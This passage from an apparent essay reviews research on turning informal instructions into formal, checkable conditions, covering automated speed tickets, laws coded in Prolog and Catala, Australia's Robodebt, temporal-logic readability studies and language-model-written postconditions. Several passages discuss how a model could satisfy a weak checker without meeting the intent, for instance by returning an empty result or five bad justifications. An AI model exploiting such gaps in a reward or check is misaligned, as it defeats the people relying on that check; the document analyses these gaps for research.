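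This result supports the letter less than it seems to, because the volunteers were asked whether the customer had broken the rule, alongside separate questions about the wording and the purpose. The later study found that people lean more towards the wording when there is a separate question about blame. The owner might have answered quite differently if asked which of the eight he wanted to keep out.

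People were as sure that the guide dog was a dog as they were about the quiet dog in the purse, and thought it bothered customers just as little. Yet only 48 per cent said that its owner had broken the rule, compared with 90 per cent for the quiet dog. Neither the rule's words nor its stated purpose can account for this difference. Many participants probably assumed that a ban on dogs does not cover guide dogs. Hart thought that rules are always open to unlisted exceptions of this kind. An engineer who coded both the ban and its stated purpose would still have missed this exception.

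Disagreement among strangers limits a checker only if the checker has to satisfy all of them. If one restaurant owner gives the instruction, only his view of guide dogs counts, and a condition could match it perfectly. But the split shows that an agent can't reliably work out his view from the sentence "no dogs", even when it also knows the reason, so it has to ask him. With a shared folder, the limit applies in full whenever team members disagree about whether they need a file, because each of them will judge the result.

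The letter of a rule can also be the wrong target when people agree on whether the rule was broken. Nearly every child agreed that Timmy, with his large backpack, had broken the rule, so a checker that counts books would have matched their reading almost perfectly. Keeping him in at recess because he failed that check would have gone against the wishes of 36 of the 37 children who heard that version.

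### Judging a story and accepting a result

A vignette (a short written case) gives the rule's purpose, often in the sentence after the rule, and includes only the facts that matter, so readers skip much of the work an agent has to do. The children didn't have to discover that the teachers were worried about dirt, or notice the size of the backpack among many other details. An agent in the shared folder has to find the two-year-old contract before it can consider letter and spirit, and people who do well with vignettes might still miss it.

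Whether people would punish someone is also a poor measure of whether they would accept the result. Someone can forgive Timmy because he meant well and still want two of the books back. A team may not blame an agent for deleting the old logo, but it will reject the result. Questions about tickets and recess therefore probably make people look more tolerant than they would be of work done for them. The participants also had nothing to lose, whereas the designer would have to draw the logo again.

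People can also comply with a prohibition, such as the ban on dogs, by doing nothing, but an agent told to tidy a folder has to act. Experiments on prohibitions therefore can't show how people judge a half-finished job, or one that achieves the right result by a method they dislike.

The researchers wrote most of their cases so that a rule's words and purpose would conflict, so the percentages don't measure how often such conflicts arise in an office. Many of the participants were online workers, social media users or museum visitors judging rules that someone else had made. A closer test would have people give an agent an instruction about their own files and then accept or reject what it did. Strangers who knew only the instruction could judge the same results, and their disagreements with the files' owners would show what the owners had left unsaid.

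## Experiments on writing and reading formal rules

In the experiments on dogs and library books, participants judged rules that someone else had put into words. To build a checker, somebody has to write the rule as code, and the person who gave the instruction may then have to approve the code. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly with small groups of students and specialists.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

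Programs written to enforce the same speed limit can produce very different results, even though they only have to compare two numbers. Speeding is also usually an offence of strict liability, so it doesn't matter what the driver knew or intended. In a 2013 experiment, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, each working alone, write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

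According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point and had two weeks. They all received the same speed readings and speed limits, so they had no reason to disagree about the facts. Their programs differed because they had to make decisions that the law left open.

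Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second, and a car travels at 57 miles per hour for five minutes where the limit is 55. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 300 tickets. A program that merges consecutive readings above the limit into one offence issues one ticket, or two if the car slows to 55 for a second halfway through. A program with a tolerance of five miles per hour issues none.

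An officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide where one offence ends and the next begins, because he doesn't follow the car for an hour. The law therefore relied on something like a domain assumption, that whoever enforces it sees only moments of each journey. A continuous sensor makes this assumption false. The test car also exceeded the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to it. This would seldom matter with a police officer, who typically allows five or ten miles per hour over the limit.

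The researchers attributed part of the variation to whether the student programmers enforced the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, or its intent, which tolerates minor ones. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers also asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself. This suggests that many of the students had written a condition they would not accept themselves, though it doesn't prove that the programs were unfair, since drivers have an interest in avoiding tickets.

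The experiment also included a possible remedy, a detailed written specification. One group of programmers had to implement "the letter of the law", while another worked from the specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked and the researchers also explained aloud. If the second view of the gap is right, and ordinary rules formalize well enough once someone supplies the details, the programs written from the specification should have agreed closely. The accounts by Ars Technica, Robohub and the Oxford Uehiro Centre give only the range for all 52 programs together, so they don't show how far the specification narrowed it. The researchers recommended a specification and rigorous testing as precautions against wide variation.

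Even perfect agreement in that group would have supported the second view only in part. If a specification's author has already set the tolerance at five miles per hour, every competent programmer will write code that issues the same tickets, whether or not the public or the legislature would have chosen five.

An authority can make this decision openly. *Data Enforced* (2021), a study of speed cameras in Washington DC, reports that the cameras issue a citation only when a vehicle exceeds the limit by more than 11 miles per hour, so on a road with a limit of 50 the threshold is 61. A year after a camera was installed on one such road, 99 per cent of drivers were at or below the threshold, and the average speed was 50. Many drivers must still have been slightly over the posted limit, which the city evidently accepts, but the average suggests that most did not treat 61 as the new limit.

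A fixed tolerance still can't take account of a driver rushing an injured child to hospital. In the later article *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out that an algorithm requires people to make every contextual decision in advance, whereas an officer or judge can make some of them afterwards. They propose that authorities who automate one stage of enforcement should deliberately preserve human judgement at another. For the shared folder, a program could list the files it would delete, and a person could look through the list before anything is deleted.

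### Coding the same copyright law three times

The West Point students had no legal training, which might explain some of their disagreement. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave a similar job to three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on turning Australian legislation into code.

In the first week, each assistant had up to seven and a half hours to encode four sections of the Copyright Act without talking to the others. These sections allow "fair dealing" with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. The assistants used Defeasible Deontic Logic, a language of if-then rules whose conclusions can be obligations, permissions or prohibitions, and in which one rule can override another. On average, the assistants' rules were only 4.27 per cent similar.

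At the start of the second week, the three met online for two hours and agreed on the key legal terms their rules would use. They then worked separately again, on three other sections of the Act. They could consult the agreed list but not change it. Average similarity rose to 57.64 per cent. Witt and colleagues attribute the rise to a combination of manual and automated methods for checking the code.

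The first figure probably exaggerates how much the coders disagreed about the law. One coder might call a condition "research_use" and another might call it "purpose_is_research", and a program that compares the two files would count them as different conditions. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice or from the choice of sections. Witt and colleagues changed the sections so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text, but as a result nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the meeting. The experiment shows that trained colleagues can encode the same law very differently, but three coders are too few to show how much lawyers in general would differ.

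Even with the agreed terms, the coders still had to interpret vague words, sentences whose grammar allowed two readings, and provisions that overlapped with others in the same Act or elsewhere. Some definitions contained inclusive lists, which name some members of a category without excluding others, so coders had to decide how to treat anything not listed. Witt and colleagues resolve many such questions by checking the code against the Act's definitions, earlier cases and the courts' usual approach to interpretation. They check separately that the code is well formed, because three coders can agree on a rule that a court would reject.

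They accept that some difficulties can't be resolved in advance, including those that depend on facts nobody has yet established. For example, whether a critic's use of a photograph is fair may depend on details of that use. Here, a coder can write "if the dealing is fair" and have the program prompt a person for the answer. The rule is then formally correct, but the hardest part of the check is still in English.

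A team could hold a similar meeting to agree on what "needed" and "old" mean before anyone writes a checker for its folder. The meeting would probably expose some disagreements early, but the team would have to settle them itself because it has no court to tell it which definition is correct.

### Sixteen wrong readings of one short formula

The person who gave the instruction could have someone else, or a language model, write the formal condition and then check it, but only if they can read it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people read and write linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for conditions on a sequence of states. Engineers use it to verify systems, and roboticists use it to specify what a robot's plan must achieve. Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker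 nor the audience noticed.

LTL adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G(x) means that x holds in every state from now on, F(x) that it holds in at least one, and X(x) that it holds in the next state. The formula x U y means that y eventually holds and that x holds until then. One question asked participants to translate this formula into English, where R means that a red light is on:

R → X(X(X(R)))

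The formula means that if the light is on in the first state, it is on three states later. People commonly misread it to mean that *whenever* the light is on, it is on again three states later. That would require a G around the whole formula, because without one the condition applies only at the start. Sixteen answers contained this mistake, including four from researchers who had used or studied LTL before.

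Suppose a team wants a contract to remain in a folder from each day to the next and approves the formula C → X(C), where C means that the contract is in the folder. The formula protects the contract only from the first day to the second, so an agent could delete it on the third day and still satisfy the formula.

Translating from English into LTL proved harder than translating from LTL into English.

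| Participants | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud (2022) | 47% | 24% |

One of the sentences to translate said that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A correct translation is (¬R) U (R ∧ X(G(¬R))), which means that the light is off until some state in which it is on, and then stays off for ever. It is easy to write F(R ∧ X(G(¬R))) instead, but this only requires that the light is on at some point and then stays off for ever, so it is still true if the light flashes several times before that point. Four of the researchers' answers seemed to rest on the assumption that F refers to the first time the light comes on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

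These error rates don't estimate how often people go wrong at work. The researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round with 90 students, and participants answered them without software that could test what a formula means. Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English. For example, "Blue will turn on" might or might not mean that the blue light is off now. Of the 57 students' 285 translations into LTL, 18 were correct for a reading the researchers had not intended. The formulas were very short, though, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that longer ones hide further problems.

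### Whether approval means anything

Someone who approves a checker has to work out whether every result that satisfies its formula would be acceptable, which takes more than translating the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to take a flag home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification for blue's plans, written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL. They then chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some such plan could lose, or no plan can meet it.

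The 62 participants answered 30 questions each and got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them without reading any would score about 50 per cent. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because they got no credit for correctly rejecting a specification if they gave the wrong reason.

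People were also biased towards approval. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but missed the flaw in most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone checking the goal "no file older than 90 days remains" can easily do the same, approving it after picturing a tidy folder that meets the condition without considering that an empty folder also meets it.

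Thirteen participants said they were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. They scored somewhat better than the others, but they were very confident and no less confident when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, though the difference was too small to be useful. An expert's confidence that a condition is right may therefore be weak evidence that it is. Thirteen people are too few to show how well experienced engineers would do, especially since, as Siu and colleagues point out, experts don't usually check specifications by hand.

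Everyone in this experiment knew what blue wanted, because the rules of the game defined winning. The errors therefore came from reading the specification or working out its consequences. In an office, an engineer who can read the condition may not know which files the team needs, and the team may not be able to read the condition. Suppose that half of the conditions an agent proposes are right, and that a user approves 80 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the faulty ones. An approved condition then has a 57 per cent chance of being right, only slightly better than the 50 per cent chance before review.

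Real users would have the advantage of knowing their own system and having more to lose than the participants, who were new to the task and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. But the specifications in the experiment contained at most 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that all but the simplest mobile robots need much longer ones. Siu and colleagues don't treat their figures as a measure of performance in real use. The experiment does count against the general claim that formal specifications are inherently readable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made some version of this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

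### Making conditions easier to check

Siu and colleagues tested whether plainer language helps by presenting specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The text had no unfamiliar symbols, so these were not the only obstacle. Prior knowledge may be another. In earlier experiments by Vinter, which Siu and colleagues describe, even trained computer scientists tended to reason from what they knew about the real things a specification mentioned instead of from its logic. Readers may make the same mistake with a condition about contracts and folders, because they already know how a sensible person would treat a contract.

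English words can also introduce errors. In 2021, Greenman's 57 students used a version of LTL with "after" in place of X. Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", intending the word to connect two events as it does in English. The software accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. The course later replaced "after" with "next_state", which seemed to help.

Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between several specifications, or showing them examples of behaviour that a specification allows. Some programming tools similarly have the user confirm tests. A person who can't read the 90-day condition can still say at once that an empty folder is unacceptable. The choice of example matters, though, because a tidy folder that passes would only encourage them to approve the specification. A program can generate many folders that pass, but without some information about what the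 team would object to, it may never show the one with the missing contract.

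## Surveys of requirements and laws running as code

Engineers and governments routinely turn sentences into formal conditions, even though people make many mistakes with formulas in experiments. Collections of this work are the best observational evidence that practical goals can be formalized well enough. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett gathered 555 conditions that people had written to check models of communication protocols, aircraft electronics, databases and other systems. Of these, 511 (92 per cent) fitted one of eight patterns.

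### Two of the eight patterns

A specification pattern is a template for a formula, with blanks for events or states. The table gives two patterns in linear temporal logic, the notation used in the experiments by Greenman and colleagues. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until".

| Pattern | English sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Whenever a server asks to register, it eventually appears in the register. | G(ask → F(registered)) |
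| Precedence | The system grants a lock only after a request. | F(grant) → (¬grant U (request ∧ ¬grant)) |

The templates save people from inventing such formulas. One of Dwyer and colleagues' examples is the requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The requirement is easy to understand, but its formula has five nested "until" operators. Four fifths of the conditions in the collection were simpler and required that one thing always follow another, that something always hold, or that something never happen.

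An instruction can fit a formal pattern that misses part of its meaning. Suppose the team tells its agent, "Delete files only after we approve." This fits the precedence pattern, with "delete" in place of "grant" and "approve" in place of "request", but the formula restricts only deletions before the first approval. If the team approves one deletion in January, the formula lets the agent delete any file for the rest of the year. Dwyer and colleagues warn that the pattern does not pair each grant with a separate request.

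The sample also favoured conditions that fit. Most of the 555 already existed as formulas, so requirements that people had failed to formalize, or had never tried to, had little chance of being included. The three researchers or their collaborators and students supplied 304 of the conditions, and wrote 139 of those after the pattern system existed. All 139 fitted, but without them the share is still 89 per cent (372 out of 416), so including them makes little difference. The shortage of requirements that are hard to formalize could make a large difference, but these data give no way to estimate it.

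### Starting from engineers' own sentences

*Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain* (Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas, 2014) avoided much of this selection by using all 100 requirements in documents that engineers at the Swedish truck manufacturer Scania supplied from their usual work. About 70 per cent fitted a pattern from an extended version of Dwyer's system. Another 24 per cent described data or configuration, such as which input a signal takes its value from, and most of these could be formalized by other means. The researchers could not formalize the remaining 6 per cent.

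These figures are impressive for unfiltered English, but the researchers counted a requirement as formalizable if some pattern expressed its meaning as they understood it, and they sometimes had to ask the engineers what it meant. One requirement said that when the parking brake signal has the status "Error" or "Not Available", "the replacement value 'Not Set' shall be used". It fitted two patterns, one requiring the truck to use the replacement value at some point after the error and the other requiring it to use that value forever after. The engineer may well have meant a third thing, that the truck should use the value for as long as the error lasts.

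Under another requirement, the low-fuel warning had to come on when the fuel level fell below 10 per cent if the tank size was 900 litres or less, and below 7 per cent if it was larger. Two parameters, for the left and right tanks, determined the tank size, but the document did not specify how. Suppose a truck has a 500-litre tank on each side and both are 8 per cent full. Adding the two sizes gives a limit of 7 per cent, so the warning stays off. Treating each tank separately gives a limit of 10 per cent, so the warning comes on. When the researchers asked about the missing information, the engineer said it had seemed too trivial to write down.

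Post, Menzel and colleagues (2012), in *Automotive behavioral requirements expressed in a specification pattern system*, had earlier studied 289 informal requirements from the car-parts maker Bosch. They concluded that the same extended system suited these requirements once it had three more patterns. However, they included only requirements about behaviour, and for those the Scania study also reached 92 per cent.

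Robotics provides the clearest evidence of what such percentages leave out. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) built a catalogue of 22 patterns for mobile robots from 245 requirements in research papers. Their introductory example is "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not mean in that order. They then took 436 requirements in English from tools for programming robots. Two of the researchers independently decided whether the patterns could express each requirement, whether it was ambiguous, and which patterns it needed.

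| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| At least one researcher found it inexpressible | 66 |
| At least one researcher found it ambiguous | 102 |
| Both found it clear but chose different patterns | 156 |
| Both found it clear and chose the same patterns | 112 |

Of the 436 requirements, 370 (85 per cent) could be expressed, but the two researchers agreed on how to express only 112 of them, or 42 per cent of the 268 that both considered clear. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, since two combinations of patterns can amount to the same condition. But the researchers were experts using their own catalogue, and in many cases neither noticed that the sentence could be read another way. An agent that asks only when it sees an ambiguity would not have asked about the 156 requirements that both considered clear but expressed differently.

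Menghi and colleagues also report 92 per cent coverage of 1,251 conditions that already existed as formulas. Most of these came from one tool, and only about 35 per cent of that tool's formulas matched the catalogue at first. The researchers reached the higher figure by adding variants to the catalogue, rewriting some formulas and counting simple statements about the starting state. This is a sensible way to build a catalogue, but it means that high coverage partly results from the researchers' own adjustments.

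### How much of a document can be measured

Patterns describe how events relate over time, but many requirements concern how well a system does something, such as how fast or how reliably. In *An investigation of how quality requirements are specified in industrial practice*, Berntsson Svensson, Olsson and Regnell (2013) analysed a specification for a subcontractor in the mobile phone industry. It contained 2,178 requirements, of which 827 concerned quality, and 56 per cent of those were quantified. The other 360 or so, about a sixth of the whole document, had no figure to test against. A customer and a subcontractor have good commercial reasons to agree on figures, so less formal requests probably contain fewer.

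A requirement can sound vaguer than it is. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, classified 530 requirements that companies had labelled "non-functional", meaning that they describe how a system should do something rather than what it should do. Engineers usually document these separately, in rather vague words and without measurements. Eckhardt and colleagues found that most of the 530 did describe what the system should do, and argue that engineers could treat many of them like any other requirement. If so, some requirements look unmeasurable only because engineers habitually write them vaguely, and a fit criterion could replace the vague wording. The study did not address whether that criterion would match what the customer wanted.

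### The British Nationality Act as a program

Statutes resemble everyday instructions more closely than engineering documents do, because they use ordinary words and expect people to interpret them. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program". They had translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which one writes facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. The Act's first rule becomes roughly this:

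*x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act came into force, and on the date of birth a parent of *x* was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

The translation is close enough to the statute that a lawyer can compare the two, but the next provision requires a decision about logic. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A Prolog program can treat the contrary as not shown whenever it fails to prove it from the facts it has. The program then treats the child as a citizen until somebody enters a fact about the parents, which may reverse the answer. A court would also want to know who had looked for the parents and how thoroughly they had searched.

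The word "settled" is harder. The Act defines it as being ordinarily resident in the country without any immigration restriction on the length of stay. The program can apply that definition only if it is told whether someone is "ordinarily resident", a phrase the House of Lords considered in 1982 in a dispute over student grants. Applicants for naturalisation must also be "of good character". The program can ask its user whether an applicant is, and continue from the answer, much as the Act leaves the decision on naturalisation to the Home Secretary.

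Philip Leith, a legal scholar in Belfast, attacked the project the same year in "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming". He denied that a statute contains clear rules that a programmer can simply write down. In his view, a rule is clear only after lawyers and courts have argued about it, and a programmer who reads the text literally adopts one side's interpretation without noticing. This claim is stronger than Hart's, since Hart thought that every rule has a core of plain cases. Hart seems closer to the truth about the first rule of the Act, because officials decide most claims under it from a birth certificate and a parent's passport, without any argument. But Leith's objection applies to "ordinarily resident" and "good character", where the program depends on the user to judge whether the term applies.

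Sergot and colleagues chose the Act partly because it was relatively self-contained and free of many complications of legal reasoning. Their success with it is therefore weak evidence about statutes in general.

### Benefits, deadlines and closed lists

Later projects have gone into practical use. OpenFisca, which began in the French government in 2011, is free software for calculating taxes and benefits. Programmers write each rule as a short formula that applies to a person or household for a given period, and public websites have used the software to estimate what a family can claim. The estimate does not bind the agency that pays the benefit. The software takes as input facts such as whether two people live as a couple, which an official has to establish in a disputed case.

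Catala, another French project, is a programming language designed for statutes. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain that it follows the way legislators write, with a general rule followed by exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its result. If no exception applies and the general rule's conditions hold, it returns the general rule's result. It reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once, and a gap if neither the general rule nor any exception applies. This is better than returning a default in a case nobody considered, because it alerts a person that there is something to decide. But the program detects only gaps and conflicts in the rules as coded, so it raises no error when somebody enters a gigantic cat as a cat.

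Writing the law out this carefully can expose mistakes in older software. Heydari and Leowald report that work with Catala revealed a bug that made the program used by France's family benefits agency depart from the law on some fine distinctions.

Heydari and Leowald's example of a determinate rule is the German law on time limits. Suppose a letter that arrives on Saturday 31 January 2026 gives someone one month to reply. The day of arrival doesn't count, so the period begins on 1 February. It would end on the 31st, but February has no 31st, so it ends on the 28th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. A program can calculate this correctly for every date, which is useful because missed deadlines are a common cause of malpractice claims. But the program needs the date of arrival as an input, and people can argue about whether a letter put through the door late on Saturday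 evening arrived that day.

All these programs are built on the assumption that their inputs are the only facts that matter. *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Sabr wa al-Taqsim*, a 2026 paper on Islamic jurisprudence, makes this assumption explicit. It defines a chapter of the law as "closed" if a finite list of concepts covers it, every future case can be described by yes-or-no answers about those concepts, and no relevant concept will ever appear outside the list. This rules out open texture by definition. The paper treats closure as a working assumption, to be kept as long as new cases fit the list, and doesn't claim that it holds in reality. Anyone who maintains a checker could adopt the same policy, but would need a way to notice when a case stops fitting. For example, the folder's search assistant reads files so that nobody has to open them, but the answer to whether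 a team member had opened the old minutes would still have been "no".

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can automate the wrong condition even when the law is clear. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a computer system to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The law based each payment on the person's income in that fortnight. The tax office had annual income figures, so the system divided them evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If they differed, the government asked the person to explain, sometimes years later. People who did not reply or no longer had their payslips could receive a debt based on the average.

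For example, a person might earn 2,600 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and earn nothing for the second half. They claim benefits only in the second half and truthfully report zero income. In this simplified example, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above 100.

| | Under the law | Under averaging |
|---|---|---|
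| Income in each fortnight without work | $0 | 13 × $2,600 ÷ 26 = $1,300 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | 0.6 × $1,200 = $720 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $0 |
| Supposed debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $500 = $6,500 |

The person has done nothing wrong and owes nothing, but is billed for all the support they received in the months without pay, which is a false fail in the terms used for checkers.

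Averaging can also produce false passes. Suppose someone else claims benefits all year, earns 2,600 dollars in a single fortnight and does not report it. The average is 100 dollars a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so the system finds no debt. Under the law, this person was not entitled to the 500 dollars paid in the fortnight they worked.

Under Jackson and Zave's test, the error lies in the assumption, included in W, that people earn the same amount every fortnight. The averaged figure is right if that assumption holds. It is reasonable for someone with a steady salary, but many people claim unemployment benefits precisely because their income has changed, so it failed most often for the people the government applied it to. Open texture had little to do with the error, because "income in the fortnight" was a determinate quantity that could usually be found on a payslip.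 The government used a yearly figure because it already had one.

The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. In 2019, the government conceded in a court case that an average alone could not establish a debt. By then it had wrongly claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. The harm came both from the condition and from what followed a "fail", because the person then had to disprove the result. If a mismatch had instead led an official to ask the employer for payroll records, the same condition would only have wasted some time.

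### Checking the structure of an argument

Heydari and Leowald's main proposal for laws with open-textured terms is to have a language model translate the law into an extended version of Catala and a small separate program check the translation. For determinate rules such as deadlines, the check would guarantee that the result follows from the rules as coded, but for open-textured rules it would guarantee only the structure of the argument.

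The example is the power of the US Congress to regulate commerce between the states. One branch of the legal test asks five questions, including whether the regulated activity is economic in nature. The model must answer each with "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The checking program confirms that all five answers are present and in the right order, and that the conclusion is consistent with them. It can't check whether growing marijuana at home is an economic activity or whether the justifications make sense, so a model could pass with five bad ones.

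One objection is that most interesting questions in law are open-textured, so the guarantee covers only the easy part. Heydari and Leowald reply that the boundary moves as courts decide cases, drawing on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule because its speed endangers pedestrians, although people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court has to treat a motorised scooter that poses the same danger in the same way. The ruling does not settle whether an ambulance is a vehicle under the rule, because the ambulance's emergency purpose is a new consideration.

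A standing instruction could plausibly become more precise this way. A team that records why it kept each doubtful file would gradually build a ranking that a program could apply. But Waismann's problem returns with the ambulance, because an unforeseen case tends to involve a reason that nobody has ranked. A one-off instruction also has no earlier cases from which to build a ranking.

Heydari and Leowald are less convincing when they call the checking program a "perfect reward signal" for training models, which a model cannot game in the relevant sense. They acknowledge that the formal version may encode the wrong rule, and they have not yet tested their system against others. A program that averaged yearly income could be free of type errors, give a result for every input and never calculate a negative debt, yet still apply the wrong rule. Only a further check, such as a worked example with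 uneven earnings, would catch the mistake, and somebody would have to think of including one. They propose taking test cases from legal commentaries, which would help where lawyers have already discussed the problem.

### From tax rules to office requests

Organisations rely every day on code that checks deadlines, triggers fuel warnings and calculates benefits, so some goals stated in ordinary language can be formalized well enough for practical use. But people had shaped these goals for checking before anybody wrote the code. Legislators put amounts and dates into benefit rules because officials have to apply them to millions of people, and engineers write requirements for machines whose signals they have already defined.

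Some office requests, such as "Move invoices more than seven years old to the archive", need little more than a date and a folder name, much like a German deadline. "Delete what we no longer need" is closer to "good character", because someone has to make a judgement before the program can act on it. The surveys don't show how common each kind is, since none of them sampled what people ask assistants to do. To find out, someone could collect a month of requests from several offices, have two people independently write a condition for each, and ask whoever made the request to judge the results. Judging from the robotics study, the two people would often write different conditions even for requests they both thought were clear.

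## Measurements of how well language models formalize intent

Language models can write a formal condition in seconds, so a team no longer needs an engineer to write one for each request. Researchers have measured the quality of these conditions mostly on short programs, for which the right output is usually known. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating a user's informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. He distinguishes this from the older problem of faithfully translating a complete text into logic, because a user's request is incomplete from the start.

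### From one test to a full specification

The "remove duplicates" example comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They took it from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The programmer wanted the second reading, which removes both 2s from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4].

The simplest specification is a single test, which requires this list to give [1, 3, 4]. The test settles which reading the programmer meant, but a program that returns [1, 3, 4] for every input also passes it. A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the output for every input. For the intended reading, GPT-4 wrote that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. A computer can check this on every run, including on lists nobody thought to test, but an empty result also satisfies it. For the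 other reading, GPT-4 wrote that the result has as many distinct numbers as the input, which is also true of a program that returns the list unchanged.

Specifications in languages such as Dafny are further along Lahiri's spectrum and can make claims about all possible lists. A separate program, the verifier, tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every input. At the far end, the specification is so detailed that software can generate the code from it. Lahiri's example is a system that produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats. A fuller specification excludes more wrong results, but the user has more to read before approving it.

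### Scoring a specification without knowing the intent

Nobody can compare a specification with an intent directly, so researchers check whether the specification accepts outputs they trust and rejects altered versions of them. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, applied this method to a specification that experts had rated "strong", for the task of finding the elements two lists have in common.

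In one test, the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] should give [4, 5]. The specification accepts this result and rejects the altered result [6], because 6 is only in the first list. But it also accepts the incomplete results [4] and [5], because it requires that if a number is in the result, it is in both lists, and does not require the reverse. It scored 0.6, meaning that it rejected 60 per cent of the altered outputs. Changing "if" to "if and only if" excludes [4], [5] and the empty list.

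The alterations have to be real mistakes. The result [5, 4] is also acceptable because nobody asked for a particular order, so a script that counted it as wrong would lower the score of a good specification.

The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores agreed with the experts' labels in most cases. It found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification only required the answer to be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of one million would satisfy it for any list of small numbers. In three other cases, a specification rejected a test's expected output because someone had miscopied the test. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. When a specification and a test conflict, one of them is wrong, and a person still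 has to work out which.

Endres and colleagues altered programs instead of outputs. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem, kept the distinct wrong ones, and added programs that the model had written with deliberate errors. On average, postconditions caught a smaller share of the unintentionally wrong programs than of the whole set. Scores based on deliberate errors therefore overstate how good a specification is.

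*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "sound" and "complete" in the opposite senses to Lahiri.

| Property of the specification | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every right result (no false fails) | Sound | Complete |
| Rejects every wrong result (no false passes) | Complete | Sound |

Endres and colleagues call a postcondition "correct" if it never wrongly fails on the tests, so a postcondition that accepts everything counts as correct.

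### From GPT-4 to the benchmarks of 2026

Endres and colleagues found a trade-off between avoiding false fails and catching bugs. When they asked GPT-4 for a postcondition covering everything a function should do, 63 per cent of its attempts had no false fails on the tests, and those postconditions caught 85 per cent of the buggy programs on average. When they asked for a simpler postcondition covering one aspect of the function, 77 per cent had no false fails, but those caught only 52 per cent.

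Another experiment used 525 past bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in large Java projects. For each function that a bug's repair had changed, a model wrote ten postconditions from the comments in the code. A postcondition counted as catching the bug if it held on every test of the repaired version and failed on some test of the faulty one. In one project, a comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, and GPT-4 turned this into a check that exposed lines over the limit.

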